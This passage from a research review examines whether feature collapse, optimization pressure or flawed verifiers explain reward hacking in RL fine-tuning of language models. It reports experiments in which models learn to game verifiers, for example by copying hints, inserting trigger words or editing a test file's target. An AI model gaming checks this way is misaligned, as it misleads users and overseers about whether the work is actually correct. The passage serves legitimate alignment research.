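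The exponential curve is thus better understood as a description of ordinary training than as a law. For the common-cause view, this means optimization pressure tends to narrow a policy but doesn't have to. These experiments used correctness as the reward, so they don't show whether keeping entropy up would reduce hacking of a flawed reward. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found a problem with narrowing that doesn't involve hacking. Models with more severe entropy collapse were also more poorly calibrated, so their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

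### What the view predicts

If optimization pressure produces both failures, feature rank should not help predict true reward once we know how much pressure a policy has been under. We can test this by training many policies with the same algorithm against the same reward model, then comparing those with equal KL and equal proxy reward. Under the common-cause view, policies with lower feature rank should have the same true reward, on average, as those with higher rank. Under the causal view, they should have lower true reward. Both views allow a strong correlation between rank and true reward across all the policies, so that correlation alone can't be used to distinguish them.

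None of the experiments described so far makes this comparison. Gao and colleagues recorded KL and both rewards but not features. Ackermann and colleagues tracked the gradient norm, sharpness and the reward model's accuracy, none of which measures the policy's features. A study could make the comparison by reusing Gao and colleagues' design and varying the learning rate and random seed to produce different ranks at similar KL and proxy reward.

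Even if low rank did predict a lower true reward, the common-cause view could still be correct. KL and proxy reward measure pressure imperfectly, and Ackermann and colleagues' results suggest that sharpness gives further information about the proxy's errors. Sharper maxima might also come with lower rank, and rank would then predict hacking without causing it. The study would therefore also need to compare policies of equal sharpness.

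## The view that the comparison with deep RL fails

The causal and common-cause views both allow that RL fine-tuning can collapse a language model's features much as deep RL collapses an agent's. A sceptic can doubt these views because most of the known causes of collapse in deep RL are weak or absent when developers fine-tune a language model, and because reward hacking has a simpler explanation. The verifier accepts some wrong answers, and the policy already gives a few of them before RL begins. The papers behind this explanation study errors in rewards and make no claims about feature collapse in deep RL, so the sceptic's combined argument goes further than any of them.

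### The two settings compared

The last column of the table gives the deep-RL finding that each difference weakens, and how far.

| Condition | Deep-RL agents | RL fine-tuning | Finding it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained | Primacy bias: partly |
| Value targets | Bootstrapped in DQN and usually in PPO | None in GRPO; a value network in PPO | Kumar and colleagues' rank collapse: almost wholly for GRPO, less for PPO |
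| Normalization and residual connections | Often neither | Both | Features wiped out by dead units: strongly; collinear features: barely |
| Number of updates | Often hundreds of thousands or more | Often hundreds, sometimes thousands | Slow loss of plasticity: strongly in short runs |
| Reuse of samples | Replay buffer, or several epochs per batch | One or a few passes | Harm from high replay ratios and extra epochs: strongly with one pass |
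| KL penalty | Rare | Common in RLHF, often absent in RLVR | Unchecked drift: only where developers use it |
| Trainable weights | All | All, or low-rank adapters | Weight growth: partly |

The clearest difference is in the value targets. Kumar and colleagues' explanation requires a network that trains on its own predictions, and rank did not collapse when they used Monte Carlo returns. GRPO has no value network, so this explanation can't apply to it. PPO-based RLHF still trains a value network, usually on a mix of observed rewards and the network's own predictions. A setting called λ controls the mix, and at λ = 1 only observed rewards count. At λ = 0.95, a common choice in deep RL, a final reward that arrives after 100 tokens gets a direct weight of 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%, and the network's predictions supply the rest. The lack of a value network is a weaker objection to Moalla and colleagues'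 findings, since they saw collapse in the policy's features.

Whether clipping has any effect depends on whether samples are reused. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) takes at most one optimizer step on each batch. At that step the policy hasn't changed since it wrote the answers, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. A failure of clipping therefore can't explain hacking in such a run, although a step on one prompt can still change the answers to others. With several passes over the same samples, the ratios can move away from 1 and clipping can fail again. Repeating prompts is milder than repeating samples, because the policy writes new answers each time.

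Many RL fine-tuning runs are also short. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, 2026) used fewer than 300 training updates, and *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used at most 625 batches and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so with one step per batch, a weight could move by about 0.002 over the whole run. By contrast, Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant improved for 3 million steps before its performance collapsed. But Luo and colleagues trained language models for over 5,000 steps, and runs of a few hundred steps provide little evidence about runs of that length.

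A pretrained model begins RL with features that already distinguish a huge range of texts, so it should be less prone than a random network to overfit its first experiences. But it can still start RL with low plasticity. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that excessive supervised fine-tuning left policies with over-confident token probabilities and sharp loss surfaces, and that later RL improved them little. A method that restored plasticity before RL gave better results. This is a good reply to the claim that pretraining removes the problem, but it doesn't connect the problem to overoptimization, because if RL can hardly change a policy, it should also have trouble raising that policy's score on a flawed reward.

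Transformers add each layer's output to its input, so a layer of dead units removes only that layer's contribution. Normalization also rescales the final features, which keeps them from shrinking toward zero. A transformer is therefore unlikely to develop the near-total inactivity seen in the last hidden layer of Moalla and colleagues' agents. But neither design choice prevents features from becoming collinear. Suppose that different inputs have perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, and that training adds to each the same vector of length 10, which is perpendicular to all of them. The cosine between any two inputs' features rises from 0 to 100/101, or about 0.99, and rescaling the vectors doesn't change it.

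A KL penalty resembles the penalty that Lyle and colleagues used to preserve a network's initial outputs, which tended to raise feature rank. But the KL penalty acts on output probabilities, not on features, and many RLVR runs omit it. Low-rank adapters freeze each original weight matrix W and add a trainable product of two thin matrices, BA. Khan and colleagues compared adapters of rank 8, 64 and 256 in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the policy's entropy changed up to three times as much at rank 256 as at rank 8. Small adapters therefore seem to keep a policy close to where it started, but they limit the rank of the update, not the rank of the features. Large adapters can also do harm. At rank 256, a model already specialized in mathematics got much worse on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

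How badly the comparison fails thus depends on the training run. Results from deep RL give little reason to expect collapse when GRPO trains small adapters for a few hundred steps and passes over each batch once. They give more reason to expect it in a long PPO run that trains all the weights, reuses its samples and has no KL penalty.

### When verifier errors matter

A verifier can make many errors without causing reward hacking. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO when errors are random. Let w be the probability that the policy answers wrongly, and let J be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong ones that it accepts. In their simplified model,

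dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, J is 0.4 and w still falls to zero, only more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is negative, w rises to 1. Experiments on Python problems showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

This result treats all wrong answers alike. But suppose that 2% of a policy's wrong answers use a trick that the verifier always accepts, and that the verifier makes no other errors. J starts at 0.98, but it falls to zero if the policy comes to use the trick in all its wrong answers, even though the verifier is unchanged. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors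 that the policy can find and reproduce can make its accuracy stall or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests this on arithmetic problems with a verifier that accepts wrong answers containing a chosen word. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the policy mostly kept reasoning correctly and put the word at the start, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With "python", accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. How often the initial policy produces the trigger and the average advantage of answers containing it largely account for the outcomes. Frequent triggers led to collapse when that advantage was negative and tended to cause a plateau when it was positive.

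### A condition for hacking to grow

Moya and colleagues derive when training favours hacks over correct answers. They divide a policy's answers into three groups: correct answers (G), hacks, which are wrong but accepted (H), and rejected answers (N). They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of each group's log probability with respect to the policy's weights. Under exact gradient ascent on the acceptance rate, q grows if and only if

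(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative and grows with q, because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share. The first term can have either sign, depending on whether the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. Correctness doesn't always fall as q grows, because acceptance may rise fast enough to make up for it.

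In the simplest case, the policy chooses among three answers (one correct, one hack and one rejected) and has a separate adjustable score for each. Then q grows exactly when the hack is more likely than the correct answer. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 20% on the correct answer, 30% on the hack and 50% on the rejected answer. Correctness first rises to about 28%, because both accepted answers gain as the rejected one declines. Once the rejected answer has little probability left, the hack can grow only at the expense of the correct answer, and correctness falls toward zero. If the correct answer starts at 30% and the hack at 20%, correctness approaches 100% instead. This toy case has no features, yet it reproduces the rise and fall of overoptimization.

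Moya and colleagues also simulated policies that score each answer from a fixed four-dimensional feature vector. At the start, two-thirds of answers were accepted. When hacks made up half of the accepted answers, correctness fell from the start. When they made up 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept improving. The features were fixed, so their rank could not change. Hacking can therefore grow without representational collapse during training, as it can in best-of-n selection. However, moving the features of the rejected answers changed whether and when correctness declined, so the initial share of hacks doesn't determine the outcome alone. In a network whose features change during training, those changes could determine whether correctness declines, so the simulations don't rule out the causal view.

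### Twenty rounds of GRPO

Next they tested a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with low-rank adapters and no KL penalty. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the correct final pair but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before RL, supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers trained the policy to produce all three. GRPO then ran for 20 rounds, with 16 sampled answers in each.

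| | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| After GRPO with audits | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

All five random seeds showed the same pattern. A second mixture of supervised examples gave a similar result, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%. In the runs in the last row, a trusted check audited a quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and an extra correction pushed the policy away from the hacks the check found. Both sets of runs began from the same weights and sampled the same number of answers. Better information about correctness reversed the outcome without any intervention aimed at the features.

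These runs are good evidence that hacking can take over before slow feature decline has time to develop. They are weaker evidence about how hacking begins in practice, because the researchers taught the model the hack, which was already more common than the correct answer. Moya and colleagues also did not measure feature rank.

One of their proofs rules out feature rank as a general hacking detector. Two tasks can have the same prompts and the same verifier, even if every accepted answer is correct in the first task and some accepted answers are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the same random choices produce the same sequence of policies, with the same weights and features. Feature rank is therefore identical in a run with hacking and a run without it. No monitor that uses only the training record can always tell the two apart, although knowledge of the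 task can help. Collapse could still cause hacking by changing which answers the policy gives, but whether those answers were hacks would depend on the task.

### Hacking seeded by supervised examples

Countdown-Code shows how a small initial tendency to hack can arise by accident. A model receives a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward on whether the expression solves the original problem. A model can therefore cheat by editing either file. When one model couldn't reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

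Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight instruction-tuned models with GRPO alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the former ended with a hacking rate of about 60%. The other six improved at the real task. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before RL. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 hacks (about 1.2%).

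All six began RL with a hacking rate near zero. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the rate then rose to 80–90% during training and above 96% in the final evaluation, while the true reward dropped. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the hacks from the supervised data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same RL, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. This is strong evidence that the hacking examples in the supervised data caused the later hacking in that model.

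The proportion of hacks in the supervised data also mattered. For three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the supervised set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Hacking began later with 5% than with the higher proportions. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three proportions, while Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the lowest and roughly half with the other two.

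The two models that hacked most after supervised training used rank-128 adapters, so hacking did not require training all the weights. Their hacking also spread to other programming problems. But the simple account has trouble explaining why hacks win if they start near zero and correct answers are more common. A likely answer is that hacks win on the hard problems, which the averages obscure. On a problem the model can't solve, a single hack among eight attempts gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failed attempt gets about −0.38. RL strengthens the hack there, and the habit can spread to problems the model could have solved. The causal view also relies on this spillover between prompts, but ordinary generalization could produce it without any loss of feature rank, and Khalifa and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish the two explanations.

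### Cases the reward's flaws don't settle

Verifier errors do not always lead to hacking. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks, using either their original tests or a much larger set. The original tests accepted many wrong programs. After 400 GRPO steps without a KL penalty, the model trained on them had earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the model trained on the larger set, but scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks. About 15% of its rewarded programs failed the larger set, both early and late in training, and this share did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. Zhang's audit found that roughly half of these programs were wrong. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected.

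Even so, the flaws were predictable before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the original model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the larger set. This share predicted which tasks would reward such programs during RL, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The wrong programs seem to have been real attempts at the tasks with no common trick, so the policy had no single trick to reuse across tasks. The result fits the view that the kind of error matters, at least for small models and short runs.

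Changing the reward can also change how often the same model hacks it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. With a reward that scored only the form of the response and favoured refusals, a large judge model classed 42.6% of a 2-billion-parameter model's responses as hacks. When the reward also compared responses with reference answers, this fell to 25.5%. The same change lowered the share from 18.3% to 11.9% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

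But the training algorithm also mattered. Yao and colleagues tested three algorithms with an extreme reward for one exact refusal phrase. GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53% across model sizes. For RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group, it was 67% to 68%. Chance matters too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training against the same judge collapsed in only five of ten random seeds. So the reward's flaws alone can't determine the outcome, even if feature collapse plays no part in it.

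The small testbeds also don't rule out a second cause of reward hacking in larger runs, such as the interference between problems that Nguyen and colleagues reported. In a long run, a reward flaw could start the hacking, and a loss of feature rank could later make it spread faster.

### What the view predicts

If the comparison with deep RL fails, reward hacking should appear while feature rank is normal, and its onset should follow from the reward's flaws. The strict version of this view, in which only those flaws matter, is already hard to defend. A more plausible version holds that the policy's initial behavior, the training algorithm and chance also matter, but that feature rank does not further help predict when hacking starts.

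Onset times offer a way to test this view. Gupta and Joshi report a study that planted eight biases in judge models. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A new study could plant similar flaws, measure how often the initial policy triggers each one on every prompt, and track feature rank on a fixed set of texts. It would need policies that initially trigger the flaws at similar rates but differ in rank. If the low-rank policies consistently began hacking sooner, that would be evidence against the view. If rank did not affect onset but hacking sped up whenever rank fell later in training, the reward's flaws would explain how hacking starts, and collapse might still help explain how far it progresses.

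## Do a language model's features shrink during RL fine-tuning?

The three views first differ in their predictions about feature rank. On the causal view, it must fall substantially before quality declines. On the common-cause view, it should fall as optimization pressure builds. The sceptic expects it to stay roughly normal. Two groups have examined the features of language models trained with RLVR. One found that feature rank fell steadily, and the other found that the features hardly changed. These findings are consistent once we work out how large each change is.

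### RankMe through three stages of post-training

Li and colleagues analysed public checkpoints of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers trained it with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on preference pairs, then RLVR. At each checkpoint, Li and colleagues computed RankMe from the last-token features of 15,000 sequences of web text, so the variety of the model's own answers couldn't affect the result.

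RankMe rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. Li and colleagues don't state how far it fell, but the axis on their RLVR plot is marked from 1,110 to 1,170, so the drop was probably about 5% at most. The axis on their plot of all three stages runs from 700 to 1,200, which suggests that RankMe rose far more during the first two stages than it fell during RLVR.

Li and colleagues also tested the model on AMC-23, which has 40 competition mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, it scored higher than the DPO model at pass@16 but lower at pass@256. The pass@256 axis runs only from 89% to 92%, so the decline amounts to about one problem, and it comes from a single training run. They suggest that RLVR compresses the features toward directions that earn reward and thereby limits exploration, but they describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

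The rise in feature rank during DPO poses a difficulty for the view that representational collapse causes overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that, as usual, quality rises and then falls with methods of this kind. If both results hold in the same model, quality can decline while feature rank goes up. Nobody has yet checked this by measuring quality and feature rank in the same DPO run.

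### How much a 5% fall matters

A fall in RankMe from 1,170 to 1,110 can result from very different changes. Suppose a model spreads its variance evenly over 1,170 directions. RankMe would fall to 1,110 if the model lost 60 of them, or if it kept them all and added one new direction with 2.3% of the variance. Stable rank would be 1,110 in the first case and about 43 in the second. We can't tell from RankMe alone which is closer to what happened in Tülu.

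RankMe can also fall while a model improves. Li and colleagues tracked two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia, through pretraining and found three phases. RankMe first dropped sharply while the learning rate was ramping up. It then grew two- to threefold as the models learned short word sequences from their training text. It fell again in the third phase, when accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose most. Across checkpoints of six models, accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, correlated negatively with RankMe, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. Accuracy tends to improve with training anyway, so these correlations don't show that a lower rank helps, but they do show that a fall in RankMe isn't always a sign of damage.

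The first phase gives some idea of what severe collapse looks like in a language model. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, OLMo-2-7B completed one prompt by repeating the word "dark" over and over. A model with 1,110 effective directions is far from this state.

A higher RankMe isn't always better. Among checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, those pretrained for longer had a higher RankMe and were more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on two datasets and had a judge model compare the two resulting versions. As pretraining went on, the win rate of the version trained on one dataset against the other version fell from 14% to 9%.

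To explain the phases of pretraining, Li and colleagues built a small model with linear features. It reproduced all three phases when some classes were more common than others and the features had fewer dimensions than there were classes. If either condition was missing, the final compression disappeared. The singular values of the model's features grow in proportion to their current size, so the dominant direction grows fastest. Rank can therefore fall without the bootstrapped targets that Kumar and colleagues blamed in deep RL. But the small model learns from labels, so it doesn't explain the fall in RLVR. Its analysis also assumes that training on one example leaves the outputs for others unchanged, which excludes the spillover between prompts that the causal view depends on.

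### Features that hardly move

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, asked whether RLVR works in the lazy regime, in which a network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights. Their first test builds that approximation explicitly. Let z₀(x) be the logits, the scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities, before fine-tuning. If θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after, the linear approximation is

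z_lin(x) = z₀(x) + ∇z₀(x) · (θ − θ₀).

The approximation uses the real change in the weights but assumes that every logit changes linearly with them. Nguyen and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's token probabilities and those of the approximation. They used published models trained with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DAPO (a variant of GRPO).

| Fine-tuned model | Training | KL from linear approximation | Weights unchanged |
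|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO, mathematics | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | GRPO, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Polaris-4B | DAPO, mathematics | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| GT-Qwen3-8B | GRPO, mathematics | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised, mixed | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised, mathematics and code | 17.9 | 69.5% |

These models choose among roughly 152,000 tokens, and a uniform guess over that many would have a KL of at most 11.9. The linear approximation of the two supervised models is therefore worse on average than a uniform guess. Because the approximation fails for both models, the difference between 12.7 and 17.9 probably means little.

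The next two tests look at the features themselves. For each layer, Nguyen and colleagues collected activations from the model before and after fine-tuning, subtracted the averages, and found the top k directions of each set. The mean principal angle measures how far the subspace spanned by one set of directions has tilted away from the other. For example, two planes that share a line and meet at an angle of 0.2 radians have principal angles of 0 and 0.2, so the mean is 0.1. Spectrum drift measures changes in the strength of the directions:

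‖σ(A) − σ(A₀)‖ / ‖σ(A₀)‖,

where σ(A₀) and σ(A) list the singular values of the activations before and after. RL changed both measures much less than supervised fine-tuning did, across models and layers.

Their last test uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of dot products between the gradients of the model's predictions on pairs of inputs. This kernel stays nearly constant in the lazy regime. In a kernel computed on 256 samples, RL fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct left most entries almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning changed many of them a lot.

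The kernel result matters most for the causal view, because these dot products govern spillover between prompts. If features were becoming collinear, many of the kernel's entries should have grown. The result can be reconciled with the 2025 study by an overlapping team, in which updates had a growing effect on answers outside the batch. That study's probe answers became less likely during training, which enlarges the gradients of their log probabilities. When a token's probability p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the gradient with respect to its own logit, 1 − p, grows fivefold even if the features and the kernel of the logits don't change. The stable kernel therefore favours attributing the growing spillover to less likely answers rather than to increasingly collinear features, though the two studies used different models and training data.

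### The trouble with the supervised comparison

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that RLVR is lazy and supervised fine-tuning is not. But the supervised runs may simply have moved the weights further, and any smooth network looks linear if its weights move little enough.

By a rough calculation, a weight change about four times as long as DeepScaleR's would raise the KL from 0.06 to beyond 12.7. The error in a linear approximation of the logits grows with the square of the distance the weights move, and for small errors the KL grows with the square of that error, so doubling the distance multiplies the KL by about 16. The distance needed is probably more than four times DeepScaleR's, because KL grows more slowly once the errors are big, but it needn't be enormous.

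The share of unchanged weights doesn't resolve this. Klear-Reasoner left 69.5% of its weights unchanged, more than DeepScaleR or DeepCoder, and still had the highest KL in the table. So the linear approximation can fail even when most weights stay the same. However, the share doesn't measure how far the other 30.5% moved.

The small KLs for RL also need a baseline. If an RL-trained model were within a KL of 0.06 of its starting model, assuming no change would do as well as the linear approximation, and the test would show only that the model had barely changed. A better comparison would stop a supervised run when its weights had moved as far as in an RL run, and report each model's KL from its starting point alongside its KL from the approximation. The confound matters less for the question of collapse, because the features in these models did not collapse, whether RL kept them in place through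 its objective or by taking short steps.

Li and colleagues interpret the supervised stage differently, taking the rise in RankMe as evidence of lazy learning, in which the model fits each example separately. But lazy learning leaves features nearly unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with a large rise in RankMe, and Nguyen's measurements of supervised models suggest that the features do change. The two papers studied different supervised runs, so neither refutes the other, but RankMe alone is weak evidence for or against lazy learning.

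### Easy problems, hard problems and "primacy bias"

Nguyen and colleagues use "primacy bias" to mean a policy's reliance on features from pretraining, which suit some problems better than others. Nikishin and colleagues had earlier used the term for an RL agent's overfitting to its early experience. Li and colleagues use it for the tendency to learn frequent tokens before rare ones.

Nguyen and colleagues first used a small classifier of handwritten digits, so that they could control what counted as early experience. They pretrained it on uneven data, in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest in their main setting, and then trained it with GRPO. Coverage, their name for pass@k, shrank when GRPO trained the pretrained network on common digits or on an even mixture. Training on rare digits raised coverage at first, but coverage later fell as the network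 forgot the common ones. Coverage didn't shrink when GRPO started from random weights. More uneven pretraining data also delayed progress on rare digits and led RL to change fewer weights.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems without a KL penalty. After an initial RL run, they discarded the problems that the trained policy never solved, sorted the rest by accuracy, and trained new policies on only the easy or only the hard ones. The table gives pass@128 after 512 steps.

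| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on easy problems or on the full set reduced coverage on every test. Training on hard problems preserved coverage better, but the gains over the original model were about one point or less and came from single runs. In a repeat with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems alone again did better than training on the full set, but coverage still fell below its starting level on two of the three tests.

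Nguyen and colleagues attribute slow progress on hard problems to poorly suited features, but sampling could be a simpler explanation for much of the slow progress. With 16 answers per prompt, a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time yields at least one correct answer in only 28% of groups, and the other 72% provide no learning signal for GRPO. The paper's finding that hard problems produce smaller gradients fits both explanations.

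The kernel measurements came from RL fine-tuning of the same Qwen model, so the experiment does suggest that a policy can lose coverage without a large change to its features. This suggests that output diversity and feature rank are separate in practice as well as in principle. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related result, in which researchers measured exploration from hidden states instead of token entropy. By that measure, exploration and exploitation no longer appeared to trade off.

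The results were less reassuring when Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-problem run from 512 to 2,048 steps. The linear approximation began to break down. Average accuracy on MATH-500 fell, and so did overall pass@128, but pass@128 kept rising on problems that the original model had never solved. The policy was forgetting old skills while gaining new ones, unlike the collapsed agents in deep RL that could barely learn anything.

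### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

Several papers have examined the weights instead of the features, so their results are not evidence that features collapse. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared weights before and after training across ten language models and seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. Only 5% to 30% of the weights changed. Training those weights alone produced nearly the same model as training all of them, and recovered its test accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that 70% to 95% of weights stayed unchanged in RL, compared with only 5% to 15% in supervised fine-tuning. However, Klear-Reasoner shows that supervised updates can be sparse too.

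Rounding may account for some of the sparsity. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Saving the model can erase a change smaller than half that gap, and the small learning rates typical of RL produce many such changes.

A sparse update needn't have low rank. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with nonzero entries all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, even though 99.9% of its entries are zero. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates to almost all weight matrices were sparse but nearly full-rank.

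*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) mainly finds that the strongest single direction of the update to each weight matrix determines the gains in reasoning throughout training. This rank-1 part also moves almost in a straight line, with an R² above 0.96, so early checkpoints largely predict where it will go. The apparent conflict with the previous paper arises because the two measure different things. An update can have many nonzero singular values while one direction carries nearly all of the useful change.

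That useful change can be narrow. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the effective rank-1 part preserves mathematical reasoning but not the model's other knowledge. The "reward overfitting" in the title refers to a model doing well on the test set although its training rewards stay fairly low, which is not reward overoptimization in the usual sense.

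To see what a rank-1 update does to features, consider one layer that turns an input x into features Wx. Adding the update uvᵀ gives

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + (v · x)u.

A rank-1 update shifts every input's features along the same direction u, by an amount that depends on the input. Its effect on RankMe depends on the size of the shift. Suppose the original features have equal variance in 1,000 directions, and the shift is independent of them. If the shift adds 10 times the original variance along u, RankMe falls only from 1,000 to 984. If it adds 1,000 times the original variance, RankMe falls to 63. An update's sparsity is no better than its rank for predicting the change in RankMe. DPO's updates were sparse in Mukherjee's experiments, yet DPO raised RankMe in Li's.

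### How the measurements fit together

RankMe can fall by 5% even when the main directions don't rotate. Li and colleagues report that the variances of language-model features roughly follow a power law, with the i-th largest variance proportional to i^(−α). In a hypothetical model with 4,096 directions, the width of Tülu's final layer, raising α from 0.83 to 0.84 without rotating any direction slightly reduces the share of variance in the weaker directions. With total variance held equal, the measures change as follows.

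| Measure | α = 0.83 | α = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 1,150 | 1,094 |
| Approximate rank at 99% | 3,912 | 3,905 |
| Mean principal angle from the first model | 0 | 0 |
| Spectrum drift from the first model | 0 | about 0.01 |

So a fall in RankMe like the one in Tülu could easily accompany the small drift that Nguyen and colleagues found, and the two results don't conflict. Nobody has made all these measurements on one model, though, and Tülu's features may have changed in another way. The change would barely affect the approximate rank, the measure that Moalla and colleagues used. In their collapsed Atari agents, the approximate rank fell to single digits, out of 512 units.

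Losing variance in minor directions may harm a model. Keeping only the ten strongest directions ruined OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on SciQ, and Li and colleagues found that keeping 50 was not much better. All six models they tested scored between 0.31 and 0.33, while guessing among the four options would score 0.25. But deleting thousands of directions is a far harsher test than shrinking them by a few per cent, and later weights can compensate for a small change of scale.

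Most of these measurements would also miss a collapse in which training adds the same large vector to every input's features. Both teams subtract the average before analysing the features, which removes that vector, so RankMe, the principal angles and spectrum drift would all look normal. The kernel would probably reveal such a collapse, because gradients depend on the full activations. It changed little, which is reassuring, but this evidence comes from only one model.

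For RLVR runs of ordinary length, the measurements favour the sceptical view over the causal view. A supporter of the causal view would have to argue that a small compression is enough to cause trouble, or that severe collapse happens only in runs nobody has examined. The common-cause view fits the measurements better than the causal view because, under it, optimization pressure could narrow the outputs a lot and the features only slightly.

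### Missing measurements

None of these studies tracked feature rank during a run in which the model was known to hack its reward. Their RL-trained models mostly learned from automatic checks on mathematics and code, and the coverage measurements used correctness as both the training reward and the test. The studies don't show what happens when a policy learns to use one phrase or trick that gets the maximum reward on every prompt, which is when features should shrink most under the common-cause view. Long RLHF runs against a learned reward model are just as unexplored.

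The measured rank also depends on the text used. A policy could keep distinct features for web pages while no longer distinguishing among the prompts it trains on. Measuring rank on the policy's own answers would better match the conditions in which reward hacking occurs, but repetitive answers would lower the rank even in an unchanged network. To separate the two effects, researchers could save answers from before and after RL and run both the original and trained networks on both sets. If the original network also has a low rank on the later answers, the text has become less varied. If the trained network has a lower rank than the original on the earlier answers, its features have shrunk.

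Run length is the other large gap. Tülu's RankMe fell by at most about 60 in roughly 2,400 steps, and at that pace it would take more than 40,000 further steps to reach single digits. The pace may not stay constant, though, and Nguyen's linear approximation was already failing by 2,048 steps. Only a much longer run would show whether the slow compression ever turns into collapse.

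## Does changing the model's internal geometry change reward hacking?

Interventions are better evidence about causes than measurements taken during training. Since 2024, several groups have changed or constrained the internals of the policy or the reward model and checked whether hacking fell. None set out to change the policy's feature rank, so their results are only indirect evidence about the three views.

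### Energy loss at the last layer

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measured how much a model's last layer shrinks the activations that pass through it. For input h_in and output h_out, the layer's energy loss is

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁,

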